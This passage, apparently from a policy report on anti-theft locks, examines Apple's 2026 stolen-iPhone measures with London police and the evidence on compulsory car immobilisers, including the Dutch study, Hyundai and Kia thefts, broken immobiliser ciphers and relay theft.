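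### What Apple changed in 2026

In October 2023 the police started asking Apple and Google to deny their cloud services to any phone whose IMEI had been reported stolen. This would act as a blocklist in every country, because it wouldn't need the local phone networks to take part.

Apple's main objection was fraud. Davis said more than 1,000 people every month impersonated Apple customers to get at their data or delete their accounts, and he feared such people would maliciously get phones blocked too. The police replied that Vodafone had seen no significant abuse of the British blocklist, and that a company could always reverse a mistaken block. The risk of fraud is a good reason not to block a phone just because someone claims to own it, but a weaker reason to ignore a police report. Davis said Apple wasn't opposed to acting on police reports.

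MPs suspected that money was the real obstacle. Farrell had made the same point ten years earlier, arguing that a stolen phone usually leads to the sale of a new one and that a network can earn from both. Davis denied that Apple profited from theft, but Apple bore little of the cost of the crime, and that alone could make it slow to act. In October 2025 the committee complained to the home secretary that phone companies weren't doing enough, The Independent reported. By then Apple had told the MPs that it was "now considering how IMEI-blocking could be enacted", according to the BBC's *Tech bosses could stop mobile phone theft, say MPs*.

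In March 2026 the head of the Metropolitan Police, Sir Mark Rowley, gave the industry until June to offer serious commitments and said he would otherwise ask the government to legislate. In June the force announced an agreement with Apple (*Met and Apple join forces to disrupt global criminal networks*). The police now send Apple the identifiers of stolen phones, and Apple checks whether they reappear. 9to5Mac reported that Apple had also used the shared data to block illicit software that erased stolen iPhones so that criminals could sell them as new.

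The other change was to Stolen Device Protection, a feature that requires the owner's face or fingerprint, not just the passcode, for critical changes such as erasing the phone. Malwarebytes says that Apple strengthened it in iOS 26.4, and IBTimes UK's *Apple Kill Switch Makes Stolen iPhones Unsellable Worldwide* says that Apple also turned it on by default. A year earlier, only 55% of users had it on. Davis had told MPs why Apple was wary of imposing it on everyone. His wife had dropped her iPhone and broken the camera that recognised her face, and the phone stayed locked until she got home, where the checks were less strict. Apple evidently decided that the added protection justified a few more incidents like this.

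IBTimes UK reports that the data-sharing deal cut reactivations of stolen phones by around 60%, but the figure is uncertain. According to the same article, Rowley told LBC radio that the share of stolen phones reactivated abroad had fallen from about 80% to 20% or less, a fall of at least 60 percentage points, or three-quarters. The police announcement gives no percentage and says only that "a significant number" of phones in a recent sample had not been successfully reactivated. Rowley's 80% is also close to the figures from the earlier iPhone sample, which counted connections to Apple's network. If the 80% includes failed activations and the 20% doesn't, the improvement would look bigger than it was. The lock has probably become harder to bypass, but no one outside Apple and the police can tell by how much.

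### Did the stronger lock reduce theft?

Phone theft in London was already falling when Apple made its changes.

| Period | Phone thefts and robberies | Change on a year earlier | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about 64,000 | – | Science, Innovation and Technology Committee |
| 2024 | 81,439 | about +27% | Metropolitan Police |
| 2025 | 71,867 | −12% | Metropolitan Police |
| January to August 2026 | 39,793 | −19% (from 49,136) | Metropolitan Police |

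The stronger default arrived in 2026, so it can't explain the fall in 2025. Apple's earlier measures might have helped, as Davis suggested to MPs, but the police had also stepped up their work against every part of the trade. They had seized more than 3,500 illegally modified e-bikes and e-scooters since January 2025 and were adding 20 police e-bikes that could follow suspects off the road and up stairs, according to Daily Maverick's *London police hail their expanded e-bike fleet as ‘game changer’* (2026). In CBS News' *London police use tech to tackle masked phone snatchers*, police attribute the fall to a dedicated task force. Vehicle crime in London, which phone locks could not have reduced, also fell by 13.9% in the year to March 2026.

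The location of the drop in thefts also suggests that policing mattered a great deal. In the first five months of 2026, London had 6,700 fewer phone thefts and robberies than a year earlier. Westminster accounted for 4,500 of that drop, and it includes the West End, where the mayor had paid for twice as many officers. In the rest of London the fall works out at only about 10%. Apple's change applied to iPhones everywhere, so it can't easily explain why thefts fell so much more in one borough, unless thieves there relied unusually heavily on selling iPhones abroad.

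The timing of the fall in thefts doesn't support the case for the lock either. From June to August, after the police and Apple had announced their agreement, thefts were down about 16% from a year before, compared with 20.6% in the first five months. That isn't strong evidence against the lock, since thieves may need months to notice that their buyers are paying less, as Price had found.

Police work can also lower the price of a stolen phone. In April 2026 three men pleaded guilty to handling stolen goods after an investigation into a network that had sent up to 40,000 phones from Britain to China. The police estimated that the network handled around 40% of all phones stolen in London at the time. Losing such a large buyer would reduce thieves' earnings even if phone locks hadn't improved. Comparing thefts of iPhones with thefts of other phones, as San Francisco's figures allowed in 2014,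 would be a better test of the locks, but the London totals don't separate them.

### The request for a law

The agreement with Apple is voluntary, but in June 2026 Rowley asked the home secretary for a law requiring all phone companies to publish data on stolen devices and their reconnections. The force also asked the Home office, the interior ministry, to start preparing minimum technical standards that would make any phone stolen in Britain effectively unusable. A law setting such standards could succeed where British blocklists failed, because a lock that the maker builds in before sale stays on the phone when it leaves the country. It would do less to deter theft for parts unless the standards covered parts too.

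The police cited a survey of 1,109 adults in which 83% backed permanently blocking stolen smartphones. Permanent blocking would address Farrell's worry, but mistaken blocks would be permanent too. Malwarebytes points out that someone could wrongly report another person's phone as stolen, and that tighter locks could make work harder for honest repairers and refurbishers. A workable standard would need some way to appeal a block, which criminals would then have a reason to try to abuse.

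Some members of the House of Lords had already tried to write a requirement into law. An amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill, debated in January 2026, called for cloud-based blocking and IMEI-linked locks, according to *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026) on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records. The amendment's supporters returned with a revised version in March. Parallel Parliament also records that one of them, Baroness Neville-Rolfe, wanted to change the incentives of retailers as well as criminals, because shops gained from emergency sales of replacement phones.

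The government has been sympathetic but has not promised a law. The policing minister, Sarah Jones, agreed in a written answer on 5 March (Parallel Parliament, *Mobile Phones*, 2026) that keeping stolen phones off cloud services could reduce their market value. She said the Metropolitan Police was leading the work with technology companies. In October the police still said that ministers should consider legislation. Jones responded to that month's figures by pointing to extra neighbourhood officers and new powers to search quickly for electronically tracked stolen goods. About the phones themselves, she said only that the government would continue working with the police and the companies.

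## Did compulsory engine immobilisers reduce car theft?

Compulsory immobilisers reduced car theft. The best estimate is that having one cut a car's risk of being stolen by about 40%. The European Union has required them in new cars since 1998. The evidence is better for cars than for phones, because during the changeover some cars had an immobiliser and very similar ones did not. The United States had no such law, and Hyundai and Kia sold millions of cars there without immobilisers. From about 2021, thieves stole those cars in huge numbers.

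### How the car checks the key

Most immobilisers depend on a transponder, a small radio chip inside the key. When the driver tries to start the engine, the car sends the chip a challenge, and the engine won't start unless the chip replies with the right secret, as *A Critical Roadmap to Driver Authentication via CAN Bus* (2025) explains. This stops thieves who copy only the metal part of the key, as well as those who hot-wire the car to bypass the ignition lock. Many immobilisers had weak cryptography that thieves eventually exploited, but in the early years a thief usually needed the key.

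Immobilisers came onto the market around 1990, mainly in premium cars. Car theft rose sharply over the next few years, at least partly because of the fall of the Iron Curtain. In November 1995 the EU decided to require immobilisers in all new passenger cars sold from October 1998. Many makers started early. *The Engine Immobilizer* (Van Ours and Vollaard, 2013) reports that the share of new Dutch cars with the device rose from about 20% in 1994 to 100% in 1998. The law didn't cover cars already on the road, so the rest of the fleet changed only as people scrapped their old cars. By 2010 almost 90% of Dutch cars had an immobiliser, compared with about a third of American ones.

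### The Dutch natural experiment

Simply comparing cars that have immobilisers with cars that don't would be misleading. Early immobilisers went into expensive cars, which thieves wanted most, and new cars differ from old ones in many ways besides their locks. The EU law removed part of this problem because, once immobilisers were standard, whether a car had one depended on when it was made rather than on what its buyer thought about theft.

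The Dutch vehicle authority gave van Ours and Vollaard, economists at Tilburg University, a record of every car theft from 1995 to 2008. They chose 24 models, from the small Renault Twingo to the Mercedes E-class. Allianz, a German insurer, had compiled the dates when each model first came with an immobiliser as standard, all of them between 1995 and 1998. For every combination of model, age and calendar year, the economists divided the number of thefts by the number of cars on the road. This gave them 3,597 theft rates, to which they fitted an equation:

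ln(theft rate) = β × (share of cars with an immobiliser) + year effect + age effect + model effect + build-year effect + error

The year effect controls for anything that made all cars easier or harder to steal in a given year, such as a change in policing. The age and model effects control for thieves' preferences, and the build-year effect controls for gradual improvements in other security. The equation can separate β, the effect of the immobiliser, from these other effects because different models got the device at different times. For instance, an immobiliser was standard on a Volkswagen Golf built in 1996 but not on a Ford Escort built that year.

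The first estimate of β was −0.72. Because the equation uses logarithms, this means multiplying the theft rate by e^−0.72, or about 0.49. A car with an immobiliser therefore had roughly half the theft risk of a comparable car without one.

### Protection and displacement

Part of that difference may come from thieves switching to older cars (displacement). To separate this from the protection of new cars, van Ours and Vollaard added a marker for unprotected cars in years when protected versions of the same model were already on sale. An Escort built in 1994, for example, counts as an ordinary unprotected car in 1997 but as exposed to displacement in 1999, because new Escorts had come with immobilisers since 1998.

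The theft rate for exposed cars was 0.26 higher on the logarithmic scale, an increase of about 30%. For protected cars, it was 0.46 lower than before immobilisers arrived, a fall of about 37%. The working paper treats these coefficients as percentages, which gives a net fall of 46%, and its headline figure is 50%. The journal version, *The engine immobiliser* (2016), reports a fall of 40%, which is much closer to the correctly converted 37%.

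The displacement estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.13, so the true increase for older cars could be from nothing to about 70%. The economists also checked whether car thieves had switched to motorcycles and found that motorcycle theft had been falling since at least 1995. This is mildly reassuring, although motorcycle theft might have fallen faster if cars had not been fitted with immobilisers.

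Total car theft did not necessarily fall by 37% or 40% in those years. The working paper's coefficient compares a protected car with an unprotected one from before the change, so it best describes a country where every car has an immobiliser. Until every car has one, extra thefts of old cars offset some of the gain. Suppose that half the cars on the road have immobilisers and that all of them started with the same risk. If thefts fall by 37% for the protected half and rise by 30% for the other, total theft is only about 4% lower. With nine cars in ten protected, it is about 30% lower. These figures depend on the shaky displacement estimate, but they suggest that a mandate for new products may do little to reduce total theft in its first few years, even when the lock works well.

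The effect also varied with the price of the car. The percentages in this table convert the working paper's coefficients.

| Market segment | Example | Coefficient | Fall in theft risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| City car | Renault Twingo | −0.68 | 49% |
| Economy | Opel Corsa | −0.75 | 53% |
| Compact | Volkswagen Golf | −0.34 | 29% |
| Mid-size | BMW 3-series | −0.31 | 27% |
| Executive | Mercedes E-class | −0.16 | 15% |

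Before immobilisers became compulsory, executive cars had about four times the theft risk of city cars. Yet they benefited the least, and the estimate for them is uncertain enough that there may have been no effect. Van Ours and Vollaard point to police investigators' accounts of which thieves steal which cars. People who take a cheap car for a joyride or to get home after a night out give up when it won't start, whereas professionals who steal expensive cars to sell have reason to find another way. AI chip smugglers would be more like the professionals.

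### How far to trust the estimate

The Dutch result depends on the assumption that no other anti-theft measure spread suddenly through the same models at the same time. If better door locks had arrived with the immobiliser, the immobiliser's estimated effect would include theirs. The available evidence supports the assumption. In Britain, central locking went from 35% of cars in 1991 to 85% in 2005, less than half as fast as immobilisers spread in the Netherlands, and alarms spread more slowly still. Van Ours and Vollaard also left out models that got the immobiliser as part of a major redesign. When they included only cars built within about five years of the change, the net coefficient barely moved, from −0.46 to −0.42.

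A bigger weakness is that the equation relies on the order in which models got immobilisers, and the makers chose that order, since the law set only the deadline. If they started with models whose theft rates were temporarily high, some of the later fall in theft might have happened without immobilisers.

The data also had gaps. The number of cars on the road before 2002 was estimated from how quickly each model disappeared in later years. The sample excludes sports cars, large luxury cars and SUVs. Some owners of older cars had ordered or added immobilisers, which would make the device look slightly less effective than it was. Judging by used-car adverts, these cars made up at most 10% of any group.

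Makers would have fitted some immobilisers without the law, so even a perfect estimate of the device's effect on theft wouldn't show how much of the benefit came from the law. Immobilisers spread more slowly in the United States, where they weren't compulsory, which suggests that the law sped up their adoption a great deal.

### What it cost to prevent a theft

An immobiliser added at most 50 euros to the cost of making a car. Thieves stole about one in 200 Dutch cars in 1995, and van Ours and Vollaard assumed that a car lasts 14.5 years, which implies a lifetime theft risk of about 7.25%. The 40% reduction reported in the journal version would prevent 0.029 thefts per car, or about one for every 34 cars. At 50 euros per immobiliser, preventing one theft would therefore cost about 1,700 euros. The working paper found a larger effect, which gave a cost of about 1,500 euros.

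Van Ours and Vollaard cite estimates that a theft costs society between 5,000 and 12,000 euros. At the lowest estimate, the immobiliser would have paid for itself even if it had cut theft by only 14%. The mandate therefore looks worthwhile whether the reduction was 37%, 40% or 50%, although the early years, when displacement was greatest, would look worse than this long-run average.

Immobilisers were good value, but theft is rare enough that most owners don't think about it. In a 2005 survey, almost 90% of Dutch car owners said their car had no security device beyond what came with it. Van Ours and Vollaard conclude that this neglect is the main reason for a mandate. They also considered whether immobilisers might protect cars without them, because thieves couldn't see which cars had one. California's sponsors hoped for a similar effect with phones, but Van Ours and Vollaard found little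 sign of it with cars. Thieves could often guess which cars lacked the device, because Dutch number plates show roughly how old a car is.

### Australia and Canada

Australia made immobilisers compulsory in new cars in 2001, and Canada did so in 2007. In parts of both countries, the law also covered cars already on the road, which protects older cars sooner than waiting for owners to replace them.

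Australian evidence from before the mandate suggests that an immobiliser's quality matters. The Inter-American Development Bank's *Engine Immobilizers* summarises a 2001 report by Potter and Thomas on the 116,906 vehicles stolen in Australia in 2000. Of these, 91.2% had no immobiliser, 4.9% had one that fell short of the Australian standard, and 3.9% apparently had one that met it. The bank concludes that devices meeting the strictest standard worked best.

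That conclusion is plausible, but these percentages can't establish it because they don't account for how many cars of each kind were on the road. If equal numbers of cars had each kind of immobiliser, the cars whose immobilisers met the standard were stolen about 20% less often. If those cars were twice as common as the others, they were stolen about 60% less often. If they were half as common, they were stolen more often.

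The best evidence from Canada concerns what manufacturers built. *Appeals court reinstates insurer theft claims against Kia, Hyundai parents* (Santiago, 2026) reports that Hyundai and Kia fitted immobilisers as standard to cars sold in Canada but left them out of the same models in the United States. The affected American cars date from 2011 onward, when the Canadian law was already in force. The companies' reasons for leaving immobilisers out in the United States aren't public, but the comparison suggests that a mandate can lead a reluctant manufacturer to fit them.

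### Hyundai and Kia in the United States

Most carmakers in the United States began fitting immobilisers even though no law required them. In the 2015 model year, immobilisers were standard on only 26% of Hyundai and Kia model lines but 96% of other manufacturers', according to *Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses* (2025) by the Highway Loss Data Institute, which studies insurance claims.

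Before 2020, Hyundais and Kias had theft claims at about the national average rate, despite the missing immobilisers. Claims began climbing in mid-2020. In some later months, claims for the most vulnerable cars ran at an annual rate of more than 37 per 1,000 insured vehicles, while the average across all makes stayed below three. Thieves had found a way to start these cars with only simple tools and almost no skill.

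Fortune (2022) reported that two-thirds of the 10,476 vehicles stolen in Milwaukee in 2021 were Hyundais or Kias. Thefts of the two makes in Minneapolis and St Paul rose from 384 in 2021 to 3,293 in 2022, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison leads multistate settlement with Hyundai and Kia* (2025). The announcement also links thefts of these cars in Minneapolis in 2022 to five homicides, 13 shootings and 265 motor vehicle accidents.

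Los Angeles police records link the surge more directly to missing immobilisers. *Multi-Scale Spatio-Temporal Exploratory Analysis of Urban Vehicle Theft* (Jobanputra, Mohler and colleagues, 2026) found that Hyundais and Kias rose from about 3% of stolen vehicles in 2015–2019 to about 17% in 2021–2022. Most of the rise came from model years 2011 to 2021, which largely lacked a standard immobiliser. But car theft in the city had started climbing steeply in August 2019, before Hyundai and Kia thefts surged, so the increase also had other causes.

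A study of Los Angeles casts doubt on the role of social media, which many accounts blame for the thefts. The Minnesota Attorney General, for example, attributes them to videos by a group known as the Kia Boys. The study, led by P. Jeffrey Brantingham of the University of California, Los Angeles, is described in *Hyundai & Kia Thefts Were Not Just for Kia Boys* (Walford, 2026). It found that thefts of the Hyundai Sonata in the city began rising sharply in February 2021, more than a year before the trend became national news, and that the rise in thefts predicted later searches for "Kia Boys" rather than the other way round. *Why Didn't Auto Theft Surge Everywhere All At Once?* (Asher, 2026) also finds that the timing varied from city to city. Asher wrote in 2023 that a TikTok video contributed to an enormous spike in thefts, but now thinks the explanation is more complicated.

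The videos probably spread the method in some places. But if thieves elsewhere were already passing it on by word of mouth, removing the videos would not have solved the problem. The cars had been vulnerable for almost a decade before most thieves knew it, so a low theft rate in those years was poor evidence that the cars were secure.

### Fixing the cars afterwards

In February 2023 Hyundai and Kia began offering owners a free software update that stops a car from starting without a key in the ignition. Unlike a factory immobiliser, which arms itself, the update works only if the driver has set the alarm by locking the doors with the key fob. Fortune's *Hyundai and Kia cars targeted by TikTok thieves see theft rates drop* (2024) points out that many drivers lock their cars with the switch on the door handle instead.

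The update still helped. The Highway Loss Data Institute compared cars that had the update with eligible cars that didn't during 2023 and 2024, adjusting for model, state, driver's age and other differences. Updated cars had 46% fewer theft claims and 52% fewer claims for theft of the whole vehicle. Their vandalism claims were 50% higher, possibly because thieves broke in before discovering that the car wouldn't start. Updated cars get a window sticker meant to deter thieves, but apparently some thieves don't read it or don't believe it.

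This comparison is weaker than the Dutch one because owners chose whether to get the update. Those who made time to visit a dealer may also park more carefully, which would make the software look more effective than it is. Or they may have gone because thieves were active on their street, which would make it look less effective.

With that caution, the retrofit protected the cars that had it almost as well as a built-in immobiliser would, at least against the thieves, many of them teenagers, who were stealing Hyundais and Kias. The first Dutch figure, a 51% reduction, is the most like the institute's because it compares protected cars with unprotected ones without adjusting for displacement.

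The retrofit reached a much smaller share of eligible cars than the EU mandate, which covered every new car and required no action from owners. By December 2024, almost two years after the launch, the institute counted about 2.6 million updated cars out of 6.5 million eligible, or 40%. The makers had claimed about 60% that July. The institute's total may include scrapped cars, which could explain part of the difference. Among Hyundais still insured in December 2024, uptake ranged from 42% in Wyoming to a high of 73% elsewhere.

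Theft of the eligible cars fell by much more than the update can directly explain. If 40% of cars had the update and their risk fell by 46%, thefts should have dropped by about 18%, or about 28% using the makers' uptake figure. But by December 2024 the rate of theft claims for eligible cars was around 70% below its mid-2023 peak. Cars without the update were also becoming less likely to be stolen. The institute suggests that the update and greater awareness may have put thieves off these models altogether, which would be the reverse of displacement. The craze may also have passed.

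Car theft also fell nationwide. It dropped 16.6% in 2024, from a record 1.02 million vehicles to 850,708, according to Claims Journal's *Hyundai, Kia's Anti-Theft Measures Fuel Steep Dip in US Vehicle Thefts* (2025), which also credits better supplies of parts and new cars. Strong reports a further 23% fall in 2025 in *Car Thefts Dropped 23 Percent with Hyundai Elantra Most Stolen*. The Elantra was still the most stolen model, with nearly 22,000 thefts, according to the trade magazine F&I and Showroom.

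A second retrofit is now under way. In December 2025, Hyundai and Kia agreed in a settlement with 35 attorneys general to offer every affected owner a free metal shield for the ignition, including owners who already had the software update. The states alleged that thieves could, and often did, get around the update. Owners have one year from the date of their notice to claim the shield. The companies expected to send notices in early 2026, so the first offers run out in early 2027. The companies must also fit immobilisers in all future cars they sell in the United States, which for these two makers achieves much of what a mandate would have.

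The companies estimate that shields for all eligible cars could cost more than $500 million. About a fifth of the affected cars couldn't take the software. If the institute's 6.5 million cars are the ones that could, roughly 8 million were affected, and the shields would cost around $60 per car. That is close to the 50 euros that an immobiliser added to the cost of a new car in the Dutch study, but the shield is fitted years later, is only a physical barrier, and protects only the cars whose owners book an appointment.

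The makers' other costs are still growing. The owners' class action reached final judgment in October 2024, according to *Hyundai / Kia Car Theft Defect Class-Action Lawsuit* (2022), a page by Hagens Berman, a law firm that sued for them. In September 2026 a federal appeals court revived claims against the Korean parent companies by roughly 200 insurers that had paid for thefts and damage, although a lower court must still decide part of the dispute over its jurisdiction. If the insurers win, leaving out the immobiliser will have proved expensive. Neither company could be sure of that when it designed the cars, and one advantage of a mandate over lawsuits is that makers know the requirement in advance.

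Cars that miss both retrofits will stay vulnerable for as long as people drive them. In the United States, the Honda Civic got immobilisers in 2001 and the Toyota Camry in 1992, but Brantingham and colleagues found that thieves went on targeting the older, unprotected versions for 20 to 30 years. They therefore expect thefts of vulnerable Sonatas in Los Angeles to remain above normal until about 2042, and to move into poorer neighbourhoods as the cars age and change hands, much as thefts did in Vancouver between 2003 and 2013.

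## How long did immobilisers keep thieves out?

More than 25 years after Europe made immobilisers compulsory, they still keep most casual thieves out, but they are less effective against organised thieves. Between 2005 and 2020, researchers broke four widely used immobiliser systems that relied on secret ciphers. By 2023, thieves were interfering with remote-locking signals in about 40% of vehicle thefts in England and Wales. Vehicle theft there has risen since 2016–17, though it doesn't seem to have returned to its mid-1990s level.

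### The amateurs gave up first

Car theft fell sharply once immobilisers became common in the late 1990s, according to Tom's Guide's *The Hack Volkswagen Didn't Want Car Thieves to See*. The Dutch study suggests that joyriders gave up more readily than professionals. Its data end in 2008, when researchers had publicly broken only one of the four systems, so it may overstate how well immobilisers protected the same cars a decade later.

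Organised gangs now account for most of the remaining vehicle thefts in the UK, according to Thatcham Research, the British motor insurers' research centre, cited in Insurance Edge's *Thatcham Research welcomes new offences on car theft tech devices* (2026). A gang can spread the cost of equipment over many cars, so a tool too expensive for a single joyride can still pay for itself.

### Four systems with secret ciphers

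An immobiliser's cipher is the procedure that computes the key's reply from the car's challenge and a secret number stored in both the car and the key. Manufacturers kept the ciphers secret too. This went against Kerckhoffs' principle, an old rule of cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows everything about it except the secret number.

Texas Instruments introduced a cipher called DST40 in 2000. Ford, Lincoln, Mercury, Nissan and Toyota used it in their immobilisers, according to slides by COSIC, a security research group at the Belgian university KU Leuven. Five years later, in 2005, academics worked out how the cipher operated and showed that a computer could find the secret number by trying every possibility.

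In *Gone in 360 Seconds* (2012), Verdult, Garcia and Balasch broke Hitag2, a chip from NXP that was then the most widely used car immobiliser. *Dismantling Megamos Crypto* (Verdult, Garcia and Ege, 2015) described three practical attacks on the system found in most Audi, Fiat, Honda, Volkswagen and Volvo cars. Its manufacturer claimed to have sold more than 100 million of the chips. Texas Instruments replaced DST40 with DST80 in 2008. DST80 lasted until 2020, when *Dismantling DST80-based Immobiliser Systems* exposed serious flaws in immobilisers from Toyota, Kia, Hyundai and Tesla.

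The table shows how long a computer would need to try every possible secret number, assuming a billion guesses a second.

| Cipher | Length of secret number | Time to try them all | Attack published |
|---|---|---|---|
| DST40 | 40 bits | 18 minutes | 2005 |
| Hitag2 | 48 bits | 3 days | 2012 |
| Megamos Crypto | 96 bits | 2.5 trillion years | 2015 |
| DST80 | 80 bits | 38 million years | 2020 |

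Each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities, so no one should ever be able to guess a 96-bit number. Of the four, only DST40 was broken because its number was too short. Design flaws in Hitag2 and Megamos Crypto let researchers skip nearly all the guessing, so the attack on Hitag2 took under six minutes and one attack on Megamos Crypto took 30. Some carmakers also chose weak secret numbers for Megamos Crypto, and TechNadu's *Vehicle Manufacturers Struggle With Poor Car Keys Encryption* blames the DST80 problem on manufacturers who simplified an otherwise robust system.

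The manufacturers responded very differently. According to slides by Garcia (2018), the Hitag2 researchers told NXP about their findings six months before publishing, and NXP verified and acknowledged them. For DST80, TechNadu names 14 affected models, including the Toyota Corolla, Kia Soul and Hyundai i20, and reports that only Tesla fixed the problem with a firmware update. Aamir pointed out in *Immobilizer security flaw leaves millions of Toyota, Hyundai, and Kia cars vulnerable* that owners of the other cars, which numbered in the millions, might have had to visit a dealer.

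### The court order against the Megamos paper

Volkswagen and Thales, the French defence group that had developed the Megamos cipher, asked the High Court in London to block publication of the research, and it granted an interim injunction on 25 June 2013. The court was concerned "that car crime would be facilitated", according to Bitdefender (2015).

The injunction barred Verdult and colleagues, their universities and anyone helping them from publishing key sections of the paper, so the researchers withdrew it from that year's USENIX conference (USENIX, 2015). They still gave a talk in 2013, without the technical core. They also published a hash of the finished paper, a string of characters calculated from its contents. The hash couldn't be used to reconstruct the text, but anyone who later saw the paper could repeat the calculation to check that it was the 2013 version. The paper was published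 in August 2015.

The court's worry was reasonable. When a researcher publishes a flaw in a web browser, its maker can send out a repair within days. Most cars of that period couldn't be updated this way, so publication could help thieves for years before it helped owners. But an academic commentary reproduced by the law blog Barnoldlaw (2013) pointed out that researchers commonly test commercial ciphers without an invitation. An injunction also binds only people who obey courts, so it would not have stopped a gang that found the same flaw from quietly using it.

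Delaying publication of a security flaw protects car owners only if someone uses the time to fix their cars. Six months' warning, as with Hitag2, gives a manufacturer time to prepare and a reason to hurry. A court order that blocks publication with no end date removes much of the pressure to act quickly.

Vehicle theft in England and Wales rose in the years after 2015, but the most common electronic method in those thefts doesn't involve breaking a cipher. The rise is therefore poor evidence that the paper did the harm Volkswagen warned of.

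Open review would have been most useful before the chips went into cars, because outside experts might have found the flaws while they were still cheap to fix. Texas Instruments had a clear warning in 2005, but it kept its next cipher secret too, and another 12 years passed between that cipher's launch and the published attack. Publishing a flaw isn't enough unless somebody reads the research and acts on it. The COSIC researchers expected to find DST80 in the Tesla Model S key, but they found DST40, which academics had broken seven years before the car went on sale.

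Keeping a flaw secret can be worthwhile for a few months while the maker works on a repair. Keeping the whole design of an immobiliser secret for the life of the product gave little lasting protection, and it hid mistakes that outsiders might have caught.

### Getting past the lock without breaking it

A car with keyless entry unlocks and starts when it detects the fob nearby, so the driver can leave the fob in a pocket. Tom's Guide noted that dropping the metal key removed one of the two things a thief had to copy. Keyless entry also let thieves use the owner's real fob from a distance.

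In a relay theft, two thieves pick up the faint signal of a fob inside a house and pass it to the car outside. Even a perfect cipher wouldn't stop the theft, because the messages are genuine. The cipher proves that the right fob is answering, but not that it is close to the car. Aamir put the cost of the equipment at a few hundred dollars, which is little compared with the value of a car.

Thieves can also get past immobilisers with diagnostic equipment. Drivers lose keys, so garages and locksmiths need tools that can register a new one with the car. A thief with the same tools can register a key too. As with phones, it is hard to build a recovery process that works only for lawful users.

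Offenders manipulated the signal from a remote-locking device in 40% of vehicle thefts in the 2022/23 Crime Survey for England and Wales, according to the British charity Crimestoppers. The Metropolitan Police estimates that the figure for London is about 60%. NVCRP, a partnership of police and industry, attributes most recent vehicle thefts in the UK to electronic devices in *New legislation strengthens action against keyless vehicle theft*.

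All these figures are uncertain. Relay theft leaves almost no trace, so victims often have to guess how the thieves took the car. The survey's category may also include jamming, in which the thief blocks the signal that locks the doors. Jamming lets a thief into the car but doesn't start the engine, so the 40% doesn't directly measure how often thieves beat the immobiliser.

### Did theft return to its old level?

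About 96,000 vehicles were stolen in England and Wales in the year to June 2025, up about two-thirds from 58,000 in 2016–17, according to Bodyshop Magazine's *Nearly 100,000 vehicle thefts reported in a year*, which draws on the same crime survey. Electronic methods probably don't account for the whole rise. They would if 40% of the 96,000 thefts involved electronic devices and none of the earlier ones did, because that would leave about 58,000 other thefts, the same as the 2016–17 total. But the 40% comes from an earlier year, and thieves were already using some of these devices in 2016.

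*Crime in England and Wales* (2026), a bulletin from the Office for National Statistics, reports that police recorded 312,250 vehicle offences in the year to March 2026, 11% fewer than a year earlier. The category includes thefts from vehicles. Recorded theft of all kinds fell by 8%, so most of the fall in vehicle offences may have had little to do with cars in particular.

Over the longer run, the survey's estimate of thefts of all kinds fell by 77%, from 11.6 million in 1995 to 2.6 million in the year to March 2026. This is only indirect evidence about cars, since it also covers burglary, stolen bicycles and much else. But Thatcham Research also describes a long-term decline in vehicle theft, despite thieves' more advanced methods, according to NFDA's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 strengthens UK vehicle security* (2026). The managing director of a car-leasing company, quoted by Bodyshop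 Magazine, instead sees "a clear upward trend" since the mid-2000s. Both can be right if vehicle theft fell a long way and then rose part of the way back.

On this evidence, the fall in theft that immobilisers brought about lasted even after thieves learned to defeat some of them. A likely reason is that the new methods need equipment, and often a partner and a buyer. A teenager who would once have hot-wired a car to get home still can't start most modern ones. Such thieves return quickly when cars lack immobilisers, as they did with Hyundais and Kias in America.

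Buyers for stolen cars are easy to find. In October 2026, 32 police forces seized more than 300 stolen vehicles, worth over £2.6 million, in raids on "chop shops", where criminals break up cars for parts (Jervis, 2026, *Mass police 'chop shop' raids shine light on car theft*). The vehicles were worth under £9,000 each on average, so the trade isn't confined to luxury cars. An immobiliser doesn't stop thieves from selling a car's gearbox, just as a phone lock doesn't stop them from selling the phone's screen.

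### Banning the tools and changing the fobs

Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to possess, import, make, adapt or supply an electronic device in circumstances that reasonably suggest someone will use it to steal a vehicle or its contents. The maximum sentence is five years. Using a jammer or relay device to steal a car was already illegal, but having one was not, according to Auto Express' *Keyless car theft devices outlawed at last*.

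Defendants can escape conviction by showing that they neither intended nor suspected such use. Under the Act, they need only produce enough evidence to raise this defence, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. Auto Express wrongly says that defendants must prove it. The defence should protect most locksmiths and security researchers, who need similar equipment for honest work.

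The Act became law on 29 April 2026, but the ban needed a separate order to bring it into effect. In July, *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, by the law firm DWF, still listed it among the changes to come, although Auto Express and NVCRP had both reported that it was already in force. Either way, the ban can't explain the fall in vehicle offences in the year to March, which ended before the Act became law. Unlike a better lock, a ban of this kind has the advantage of covering every car on the road at once, including those too old for any repair. Its weakness is that police have to find the devices, which are cheap.

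Manufacturers have also added a sleep mode to some fobs and let owners turn keyless entry off in some cars, according to Trackerstop's *Relay theft* (2026). Trackerstop, which sells security equipment, also recommends adding an immobiliser that requires a PIN, because a relayed signal doesn't carry the code. These measures address the weakness that relay theft exploits, but there are no good figures for how much theft they prevent. Many cars will also go without the measures that owners must find, buy or switch on, just as many phones went without optional locks.

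### A lock has to last as long as the car

A manufacturer might choose an immobiliser three years before a model goes on sale and then build the model for seven years. If each car lasts 14.5 years, as the Dutch study assumed, the last ones will leave the road about 24 years after that choice. Academics publicly broke DST40 five years after its launch and DST80 after 12, both well short of 24 years. Criminals may have needed longer to develop a usable attack, or may have developed one earlier and kept it secret.

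Attackers can keep improving their tools for as long as a car is in use, so designers of a lock that can't be updated have to guard against equipment that doesn't exist yet. This is easier for a product with a shorter working life, such as an AI chip, but harder if its attackers have more money than car thieves.

Remote updates reduce the problem, as Tesla's response to the DST80 flaws showed. Repairs that require owners to visit a dealer help much less, as Hyundai and Kia found in the United States. Software updates can't fix every flaw. If the weak cipher is built into the key's chip, the owner needs a new key. If the car can't tell how far away the fob is, both the car and the fob may need new hardware.

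## What happens when someone other than the user holds the switch?

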